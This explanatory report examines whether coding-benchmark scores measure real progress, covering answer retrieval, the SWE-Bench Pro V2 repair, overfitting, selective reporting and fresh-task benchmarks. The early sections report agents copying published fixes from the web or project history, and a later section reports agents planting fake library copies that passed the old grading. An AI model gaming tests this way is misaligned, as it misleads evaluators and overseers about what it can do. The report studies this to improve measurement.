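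Gupta and colleagues did this for the project history alone and found that the history had raised the affected models' scores by up to 6.9%. If that means 6.9 points, and Opus 4.8 gained all of them while Opus 4.6 gained none, Opus 4.8's 11-point lead on the common scaffold would shrink to about 4 points. That is the worst case, and the effect on the lead is smaller if Opus 4.6 read the history too.

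The effect was larger when the web was open as well. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study at Cursor, which sells a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. An auditing agent read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning effort, without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the runs the model had found the published fix on the web, and in 9% it had taken the fix from the history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the answer.

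Jain then gave the agents a clean history and blocked the web except for sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point.

The number of passes fell by much less than the number of retrieved answers. Opus 4.8 had passed about 637 tasks, roughly 400 of them with a retrieved answer, and it passed 103 fewer when it could not retrieve answers. About three quarters of the retrieved answers were therefore unnecessary. Opus 4.6 seems to have gained almost nothing from reading the history, though it did so on a sizeable share of its passes.

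*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the repaired benchmark, describes a similar case. One leading model, which the paper does not name, copied published fixes word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the source of those fixes was blocked, it passed only 237 of them, and the loss of 114 tasks lowered its score by 15.6 points. The paper also cites a parallel repair called SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes, a net loss of 23 points.

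For the question of progress, the most damaging numbers in Cursor's study come from SWE-bench Multilingual, where Jain gives both scores for successive models:

| Model | Answers within reach | Answers closed off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum effort | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
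| GPT-5.4, very high effort | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points with the answers within reach and by 6.0 points without them, so retrieval explains about 60% of the 14.8-point gain. The sceptical argument depends on inflation growing from model to model, and this is the clearest instance of such growth on any coding benchmark discussed so far. Inflation did not grow in this way across OpenAI's models.

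Jain notes that the size of the gaps depends on the prompt, and that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Blocking the web also removes documentation that programmers normally consult, so some of the drop in scores may come from losing legitimate help. Cursor may also have an interest in the result, since Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and Cursor has one, though the study found the largest gap on Pro in Cursor's own model.

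The published scores on Pro do not seem to contain retrieval on this scale. Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.8 is 69.2%, well below the 87.1% that Cursor measured with the web open and somewhat below the 73.0% it measured with the web blocked. For the models of early 2026, the Center for AI Safety ran the tasks with the history removed and GitHub blocked:

| Model | History removed, GitHub blocked | Developer's figure |
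|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's own tool | 54.7% | 57.7% |

The Center warns that its blocks may be incomplete, and a different scaffold could hide a small loss for the Claude models, but there is no sign of a large one. No comparable check exists for Fable 5's 80.3%. If Fable 5's score were inflated by 23 points, the largest loss in any of these studies, its real score would be about 57%, still 15 points above GPT-5's 41.8%, even if none of GPT-5's score came from retrieved answers.

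More capable models also do not always retrieve more answers. When Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with network access, 32 of its 642 runs contacted sites that host code, and 25 downloaded the project the task came from. Retrieval could have raised its score by at most about 4 points, far less than the 14 points Opus 4.8 lost in Cursor's study.

### The repair

Scale AI, working with the AI company Reflection AI, released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. Dan and colleagues had agents search for faults and software engineers decide what to do about them. An early automated audit flagged 387 tasks, which engineers revised until most of them passed a second audit. Two further searches then covered all 731 tasks:

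- An agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and gold patch, without running anything. It looked, for example, for behavior that the tests demanded and the instructions omitted. A human auditor checked its flags, which came to 161 tasks.
- Four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a language model read each failed run to decide whether the agent or the task was to blame. This flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the comparison of texts had missed.

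Twenty-three contracted engineers spent 404 hours on the 200 flagged tasks, each working in a programming language they use professionally. If a hidden test checked a behavior that the gold patch adds, the instructions had to state that behavior without explaining how the patch achieves it. The engineers never rewrote a test to match the instructions, or rewrote correct instructions to match a wrong test. If the tests themselves were faulty, they generally dropped the task.

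A task from Vuls, a tool that scans computers for security flaws, shows a typical repair. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac and, if an application's name is unreadable, use its folder's name instead. The tests required "Sample", but the instructions led agents to keep the full folder name, "Sample.app". The repaired instructions state that Vuls should remove the extension.

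Other tasks were too easy to pass. The instructions for a task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, specified which block of which function to change. Engineers replaced this with a description of the error that the user of the code should see. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the tests checked a new cache only when something went wrong. A cache that never stored or returned anything could pass, so the engineers dropped the task.

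Dan and colleagues checked each repair by blind re-implementation. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or the gold patch, wrote a solution from the edited instructions alone, and the edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This guards against gaps in the instructions that an engineer who knows the answer might overlook. It tests only whether the instructions are sufficient, so a repair that gave away too much would pass more easily.

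They also changed the grading. The old software ran the hidden tests in the same container the agent had used, so anything the agent had altered there could affect its grade, even if it was not part of the patch. Some agents that could not download a library made a fake copy of it outside the patch. Three of Gemini's runs and some by Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, passed that way under the old grading. V2 applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the project and runs the tests there. All of these runs failed under V2. In V2, the agent can also reach only the server that hosts the model while it works, and the project history no longer contains the fix.

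The release has 642 of the original 731 tasks. The engineers dropped 89, repaired 391, and left the other 251 unchanged except for the shared grading software.

### Which way the defects pushed the scores

Dan and colleagues count each of the 480 repaired or dropped tasks once, under the defect that its main edit addressed. Grouped by their likely effect on scores, the defects look like this:

| Effect | Defect | Repaired | Dropped | Total |
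|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects correct work | Tests demand something unstated | 119 | 22 | 141 |
| Rejects correct work | Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Rejects correct work | Fault in the grading software or container | 228 | 19 | 247 |
| Makes passing too easy | Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Makes passing too easy | Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | 34 |
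| Other | Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | 21 |

The first group has 403 tasks and the second 56, a ratio of about seven to one. That ratio exaggerates the imbalance, because on 223 of the 403 tasks the engineers changed only the files that control grading. In four projects, for example, they narrowed the test run from the whole project to the part with the relevant tests. The old set-up could run out of memory or time and fail a correct patch, but there is no evidence that it did so on each of those tasks. Dan and colleagues count a task as repaired if any of its own files changed, so their total includes tasks that may never have been graded wrongly.

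Without the 223, 180 of the remaining defects reject correct work and 56 make passing too easy, a ratio of about three to one. Including the miscellaneous defects, the total is 257 tasks, or 35% of the benchmark, which is close to the 34.1% that OpenAI's engineers had found.

Even that ratio probably undercounts false passes. About four fifths of the 200 flagged tasks were found by comparing texts, and the runs the language model examined were all failures. Nobody wrote extra tests, as the auditors of Verified had, to check whether accepted patches were complete. On the final set, the gold patch passes every task and an empty patch fails every task. That rules out gross faults, but a test could still accept an incomplete solution. In Yao and colleagues' audit of Verified, 7.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's accepted patches were wrong, and a similar share on V2 would lower a score of 95% by about 7 points.

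The repairs raise scores even when the models have not improved. One fault in the old grading software caused a combined 44 runs by Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to fail. On a Flipt task, for instance, every correct patch updates a sample settings file that the hidden tests also change. The old software could not combine the two changes, so the grading failed.

Clearer instructions also helped. In a set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every combination of model and scaffold had previously failed 18, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those.

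### Scores on the repaired tasks

Dan and colleagues ran eleven systems under the new rules, with 50 minutes per task. They also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks, starting from those that at least two of five model families had failed.

| System | Scaffold | V2 (642 tasks) | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
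| Kimi K3 | mini-SWE-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 95.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-SWE-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks. Each of the 642 tasks was solved by at least one system, which confirms that the repaired tasks are solvable. The runs had no access to the published fixes, so retrieval cannot explain the scores. The researchers varied the scaffold for three models, and it made little difference for two of them.

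The rise from 80.3% to 99% in four months reflects changes to the benchmark as well as a newer model, Fable 5.1. Dropping 89 tasks could alone have lifted Fable 5 to 91.4%, if it had failed all of them. The repaired instructions and grading explain some of the remaining gain. Dan and colleagues did not test any 2025 model on V2, so their results cannot show how large the gain since then would have been on clean tasks. They do show that faulty tests and missing details held down the best scores on the old version more than a lack of skill did.

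The Hard split shows larger differences between some systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra tie on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solves 46 of the 51 hard tasks and Gemini solves 30. The split does not separate the top four systems, because each task is worth about two percentage points. The tasks may also be easier than their selection implies, because engineers edited the instructions for 39 of them after choosing them, and some of the earlier failures may have come from the old wording.

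Memorization remains possible on all of these tasks. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public projects and their fixes are older than the models they tested, and that the new rules prevent agents from looking up answers but not from remembering them. They changed none of the gold patches, so a fix memorized from the original project should still pass. Anthropic's screen flagged at most 15% of the tasks on any benchmark. If Opus 5 solved that share of V2's tasks only from memory, it would still have solved about 84% of the benchmark without it. The memorized share could be larger for Opus 5, which is newer than the models Anthropic screened.

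## Tuning to public benchmarks

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro closed off the published answers and removed many faulty tests, but neither step protects a benchmark against overfitting, in which gains on the benchmark do not carry over to similar tasks elsewhere. A developer can overfit by several routes, often without intending to:

- testing many versions of a model or agent on the benchmark and releasing the one that scores highest;
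- adjusting the scaffold's prompts, tools and limits until more of the benchmark's tasks pass;
- training the model on thousands of other tasks in the same format;
- publishing only the settings, task subsets or benchmarks that flatter the model.

### The best of many variants

Every score contains some luck. Suppose an agent would pass 80% of an endless supply of tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified. On the 500 tasks that happen to be in the benchmark, its score will typically miss 80% by about one standard error:

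SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

Suppose a developer builds 20 equally good variants of this agent and publishes the best score. If the variants' results are independent, the highest score is on average 1.87 standard errors, or 3.3 points, above the true rate. The developer would publish about 83.3% for an agent that really passes 80%, and the extra 3.3 points would disappear on a new set of tasks.

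This is an upper estimate because the results are not independent. The 20 variants attempt the same 500 tasks, and variants of one model tend to fail on the same ones. If they all passed exactly the same tasks, they would get the same score, and choosing among them would gain nothing. If ρ is the correlation between two variants' results, the expected advantage of the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

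*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent, which is a correlation of about 0.6. Agents seem to be less consistent. In a study of nine combinations of model and scaffold on SWE-Bench Pro V2, discussed below, task difficulty explained 32% of the variation in results, a correlation of about 0.32.

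| Equally good variants tested | Expected inflation if independent | With correlation 0.32 | With correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 3.7 points | 2.8 points |

In the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting Verified, the best score rose 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. If the first figure came from a single agent and the second from the best of 20 independent variants, luck would explain about half of the rise. But the first figure was also a record, probably chosen from many attempts too, and if luck inflated both figures equally, it would explain none of the rise. For an agent with a true rate of 74.9% to reach 80.9% by luck alone, its developer would have to pick the best of about 600 independent variants, or of several thousand if they were as correlated as on V2. Luck of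 this kind cannot come close to explaining the later rise to 96%.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on the actual Verified leaderboard, which had 173 entries. They drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on that draw, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the results and scaled them to 500 tasks. By this estimate, the two tied leaders' scores of 79.2% were 0.9 points too high and should have been 78.3%. The method scores every entry on the same tasks in each draw, so it accounts for correlation between their results. It also accounts for most entries being worse than the leaders and having little chance of winning by luck.

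The best score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9 points of inflation. Many new records are therefore weak evidence about which agent is better. Xu and colleagues place 13 entries in a leading group that the benchmark cannot reliably rank. But inflation does not accumulate over the year, so the total rise is overstated only by the difference between the last leader's inflation and the first leader's, which could be close to zero.

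The leaderboard contains only submitted entries. A company may have tested and discarded many others, so the true inflation could be larger than 0.9 points.

Developers can avoid the problem by choosing a variant on some tasks and reporting its score on others. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a version of this for prompts. After the search for good prompts ends, they repeatedly split a separate set of test items into one part for scoring the candidates and another for measuring the chosen ones. With eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, they found that this method can change the conclusion about whether tuned prompts beat the default. Shibaev and colleagues note that developers commonly report scores on Verified without estimating their uncertainty.

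### A precedent from image recognition

Researchers in image recognition had the same worry about ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For almost a decade, they had tuned their classifiers on the same 50,000 test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how much of the progress was real by collecting 10,000 new test images in the original way. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions.

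Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The paper considers three possible causes. The new images might be harder by chance, but with 10,000 of them the margin of error was at most about one point. The classifiers might have adapted to the old images through repeated tuning. Or the new images might differ systematically from the old ones despite the effort to match them.

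To separate the last two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer classifiers. Newer ones are the product of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose more. They lost slightly less:

| Classifier | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
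| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

From AlexNet to PNASNet, the gain was 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones. Across all the classifiers, a straight line fitted the results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old images thus corresponded to a gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. The ranking hardly changed, although PNASNet fell from first to third. The researchers could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the new images, so they concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy. ImageNet scores had overstated how well classifiers would do on new photographs without overstating the progress between classifiers.

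Other work on heavily reused test sets also suggests that reuse causes limited overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, that found little evidence of substantial overfitting even though competitors repeatedly tested their models on the same public data. In the paper's own analysis, about 60% of runs that tuned a learning algorithm's settings showed no harm from overfitting to the tuning data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls tuning on the test set common practice, but it also attributes the ImageNet drops largely to a change in the images.

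The ImageNet precedent applies less well to SWE-bench for two reasons. ImageNet's test set is 100 times larger than SWE-bench Verified, so its standard error is ten times smaller, and picking the luckiest variant barely raised scores. Classifiers also learned from a fixed set of training images, whereas language models learn from public code that includes the fixes for the benchmark's tasks. ImageNet therefore suggests that a test set can still measure progress after years of trial and error, but it provides no evidence about memorization.

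Rankings on Verified have also been less stable than those on ImageNet. When Yu, Cao and colleagues applied their stricter tests, all of the top 30 agents changed rank, and the leader dropped to fifth. But the top 30 had similar scores, so a small change in any score could alter the order, whereas the ImageNet classifiers ranged from 21% to 83%. The stricter tests also measured false passes on the same tasks, not tuning.

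### Selective reporting

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents how companies can benefit from choosing which results to publish on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The site let a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon in the period studied, test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale, and an experiment on the real site confirmed that submitting extra versions helps even when they are identical. On SWE-bench, a company can do this without permission, since it can run the public tasks on as many versions as it likes before announcing a score.

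The rules for counting results leave further room for choice. *Rollout Cards* (2026) applies different rules to the same saved outputs and compares the scores:

- On τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the choice of grader moves scores by 16.9 points and reverses the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- On MLE-Bench, which uses Kaggle competitions, the same submissions score 34.2% if beating the median competitor counts as success and 13.3% if only a gold medal does.
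- On SWE-bench Verified, a gap of 15.6 points between submissions that used GPT-4o shrinks to 13.3 if tasks without a submitted patch are left out instead of counted as failures.
- On two simpler tests, one of short programs and one of science questions, the rules move scores by a point or less.

A generous rule adds to the gain between two models only if the developer switches rules between them or the rule favours the newer one. The 2.3 points on Verified are also small compared with the rise since 2023. Comparing figures from different companies is riskier, because their rules may differ without anyone noticing.

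### Fitting the scaffold

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that SWE-bench motivated the design of many of these agents. Developers who test each change on the same tasks will keep changes that help on those tasks. Many of these, such as a better search tool, also help elsewhere, but a prompt that suits the short Python fixes in SWE-bench Verified may not help with larger changes in other languages.

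Software that improves scaffolds automatically makes the risk easier to study. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) tests such optimizers in two phases on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. An optimizer first tunes the scaffold on one set of tasks and is then given new ones. One optimizer, GEPA, made strong gains in the first phase, but they carried over weakly or turned into losses in the second. With a large enough budget, an optimizer can find changes that raise the score on a fixed set of tasks without making the agent better at others.

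How much a developer can gain this way depends on how much the scaffold affects scores. For their SWE-Bench Pro V2 study, Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, 5,778 runs in total. One scaffold, the bare mini-SWE-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, have no such limit and add special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

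| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi. Inkling, the weakest of the three, lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in Pi. It solved 21 of the 51 hardest tasks in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

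Dan and colleagues then split the variation in whether runs passed or failed by its source. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Almost all of the rest, 65%, was variation from run to run on the same task. Some of that is luck, but because each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task only once, it also includes cases where a particular combination is reliably good at a particular task.

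The 0.3% figure understates the scaffold's importance. When outcomes are pass or fail, most of the variation comes from individual runs, so even a useful difference in averages explains little of it. Inkling's 7.5-point gap between Pi and OpenCode, for example, explains only about 1.3% of the variation in those two sets of runs. The model explained nine times as much variation as the scaffold, which is a more informative comparison. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also scored too close to the maximum to gain much from a better scaffold. Dan and colleagues compared ready-made scaffolds, so they did not measure how much a company could gain by tuning one to these tasks.

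Still, the result fits a longer trend in which carefully fitted scaffolds seem to add less as models get stronger. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite varied about tenfold with the scaffold, whereas the choice of scaffold changed GPT-5.4's score only slightly.

If scaffolds tuned to a benchmark accounted for much of companies' scores, the companies should report higher scores than outsiders who run every model in the same simple set-up. On SWE-Bench Verified, Anthropic's scores exceeded Vals AI's by up to six points through Claude Opus 4.7, but not for later models. On SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety, which also uses a uniform set-up, got results close to the developers'. Scaffolds may therefore have raised some earlier models' scores by a few points, but they did not produce the recent gains.

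Gaps of this size can also arise without any tuning. Surge AI, a company that sells training data, scored the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code at 26.5% on DeepSWE, the 113-task benchmark written from scratch. The public leaderboard listed the same model at 31.0% in the same scaffold. The difference is five tasks, about what chance alone would produce.

### Training on tasks in the same format

A benchmark's format is easy to copy. SWE-bench's tasks come from pull requests, and anyone can make similar tasks from other projects' pull requests. Developers then train a model on transcripts of successful attempts, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries each task repeatedly and training makes the approaches that pass the tests more likely.

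The supply of such tasks has grown quickly. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2024) released 2,438 tasks, and training on them raised scores on Verified and the easier SWE-bench Lite by up to 19 points. *SWE-smith* (2025) added 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on them scored 40.2% on Verified. *SWE-rebench* (2025), which also supplies a benchmark of recent issues, collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) added 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages, and more than 120,000 from pull requests without a linked issue.

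The Scale-SWE agent, described in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), has the largest published gain. Training on real tasks of this kind raised a small open-weight model's score on Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. Since this 42-point gain did not require a larger model, similar training may well explain much of the rise in the leading companies' scores too.

A gain from tuning to a public benchmark can be real skill. To pass hidden tests in an unfamiliar project, an agent has to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, change the code without breaking anything else, and check the result, as programmers do in their daily work. The agent may also pick up habits that help only on the benchmark, such as expecting every fix to be short or every project to resemble Django. A high score on SWE-bench Verified can reflect general skill, benchmark-specific habits, or both.

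To see whether a model has learned to program better or has mostly learned habits specific to the benchmark, evaluators can test it on tasks from other sources before and after the training. These tasks should preferably be released later and run in a scaffold that the training did not use. Gains that come mostly from benchmark-specific habits should be largest on tasks that closely resemble the training tasks and shrink as the resemblance weakens. A model that has learned to program better should also improve on the other tasks, as the ImageNet classifiers did on the new images.

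Shibaev and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven public models that others had trained for SWE-bench. They took one version of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of Verified, and made three kinds of task from 359 of its methods: writing a missing method from its description, completing a half-written one, and finding and repairing a broken one. They graded the answers with Django's own tests. They also tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table gives the change in each score, in points, after the SWE-bench training.

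| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
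| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model gained at least 13 points on Verified, but 18 of the 28 other results got worse. This is strong evidence that such training does not improve coding in general, but weaker evidence of overfitting in the narrower sense. The training taught the models to work step by step with tools, while the Django tasks give them a single prompt and no tools. An agent could therefore get better at fixing bugs in unfamiliar projects and still do worse on these tasks. SWE-agent-LM-7B sometimes failed to follow the instructions at all. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error, about two or three points for a single score.

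Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) of Surge AI kept the tools and got the opposite result in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 expert-written tasks, 1,000 in the SWE-bench format and 700 command-line tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench. None of the tasks overlapped with the benchmarks they used for testing.

| Benchmark | Difference from the training | Before | After |
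|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features; released later | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format; new scaffold | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks; released later | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Builds lasting hours; new scaffold; released later | 5.0% | 25.0% |

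The gain was smallest on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark closest to most of the training tasks. Overfitting to the format would be expected to produce the largest gain there. The pooled improvement on benchmarks released after the researchers collected their training tasks is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.004).

The individual rows are less certain. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving one of 20 tasks to solving five. On Terminal-Bench 3, the researchers left out eight of the trained model's 74 runs because the scaffold had failed, and counting them as failures would lower its score from 12.1% to 10.8%. The "before" figures for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from other organizations' runs. For DeepSWE, this makes the gain look smaller, because the untrained model scored lower in Surge AI's own run, at 26.5%. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in showing that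 its training data works.

The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests how practice on one kind of task could help with others. In a task for the web framework FastAPI with 20 listed requirements, the untrained model built nearly the whole feature but put two functions in the wrong place, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them where instructed and passed every test. Near misses like the untrained model's were common. Its failed runs on DeepSWE passed a median of 86% of the tests for the requested behaviour.

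The grading during training encouraged such care. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that the model passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. A model that met 3 of 12 requirements received 0.25, and one that met all 12 but broke an existing function received zero. Under all-or-nothing grading, a model with a 10% chance of success on a task would fail all eight attempts about 43% of the time and learn nothing from them.

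It is unclear why one study found transfer and the other did not, because they differ in many ways. Shibaev and colleagues tested much smaller models on tasks without tools. Reinforcement learning may also transfer better than imitation of transcripts, as earlier research cited by Mehta and colleagues found on other kinds of task. DeepSWE-Preview, which is unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark, was trained with reinforcement learning alone and was the only one of the seven models to improve on more of the other tasks than it declined on.

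In an earlier experiment, Surge AI raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3% by training it on long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. A model can therefore improve on a coding benchmark without practising its format. Outsiders cannot run this kind of comparison on the leading companies' models because they have no access to the versions from before the training.

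## Tasks collected after the models were trained

Outsiders can test any public model on fresh tasks, meaning tasks collected from events later than the model's training data. A model cannot have memorized the fix for a bug that nobody had reported when it was trained, so M (the share of tasks passed from memory) should be close to zero on fresh tasks. If a newer model's gain over its predecessor on SWE-bench Verified came from memory, most of that gain should disappear when both models attempt the same fresh tasks.

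### How SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live collect tasks

The slowest part of making tasks in the SWE-bench format is getting an old version of each codebase to install and run its tests. Two projects automated this work in 2025 so they could keep adding new issues.

Researchers at Nebius, a cloud-computing company, built *SWE-rebench*, which produces tasks in four steps:

1. Software downloads pull requests linked to GitHub issues. The first collection started with about 450,000 of them from more than 30,000 projects written mainly in Python. The software keeps merged pull requests that resolve a single issue, add or change tests and touch between 1 and 15 files, which left about 153,400.
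2. A language model reads the project's set-up files, such as its README, and writes an installation recipe. If the installation fails, the model reads the error log and corrects the recipe. This produced a working recipe for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. As in SWE-bench, the software keeps a task only if the human fix makes failing tests pass. The fix must also break no other test.
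4. A second model, which the researchers trained on the human annotations behind SWE-bench Verified, labels each task for the clarity of its issue, its difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

The first benchmark contained 294 of the resulting tasks, from 169 projects. Nebius runs every model itself, five times per task, with the same simple scaffold and prompt. It compares the dates of each issue and pull request with the model's release date and marks any result that includes older tasks as possibly contaminated. The release date is a cautious cutoff, because a model's training data usually ends some months earlier. In *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, Andriushchenko (2026) counted 860 tasks in monthly batches by June 2026.

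*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system from Microsoft, SWE-bench-Live. The researchers started from 2,609 popular Python projects. An agent installs a project by trying commands in a container until the project's tests pass, and a second agent checks the result. Old code often breaks with new versions of the packages it relies on, so the agent may install only versions that existed at the date of the task. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects.

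All of those tasks come from issues created since January 2024. That start date is the same for every model, so for a model whose training data runs to the end of 2024, the older tasks were created before the cutoff.

Neither system by itself stops an agent from looking up the answer, because the human-written fix is already on GitHub when the agent runs. Nebius turns off web search in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Codex. Junie, a coding agent from JetBrains, had no option to turn it off, so Nebius checked its runs by hand.

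### The first comparisons with Verified

Nebius ran seven openly available models on Verified and on 105 tasks from March and April 2025. Every model did worse on the newer tasks. The last column of the table gives each drop as an odds ratio (explained below).

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 | Odds on Verified ÷ odds on SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | 39.7% | 21.3% | 2.4 |
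| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 35.2% | 21.9% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.6 |

The two versions of DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well on the new tasks, but the later one scored 4.5 points higher on Verified. *SWE-rebench* suggests contamination as a possible reason.

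The ratio of odds is a rough way to check this. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds of solving one are p / (1 − p). If the new tasks were simply harder, they should lower every model's odds by a similar factor. The factor is between 1.2 and 1.9 for six of the models and 2.4 for the March version of DeepSeek-V3, so that version stands out. But the evidence is thin, because with the December version's factor, the March version would have solved about 25% of the new tasks, only four more than it did.

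Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap. Their best combination on SWE-bench-Live, the OpenHands scaffold with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 19.25% of the tasks, while the leading entries on Verified then solved more than 60%, some using many more attempts per task. When they ran the same combination on Verified with identical settings, it solved 43.20%. More than 16 points of the apparent gap therefore came from the settings, and about 24 points remained. They took this as a sign that agents may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

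### Harder tasks and less familiar projects

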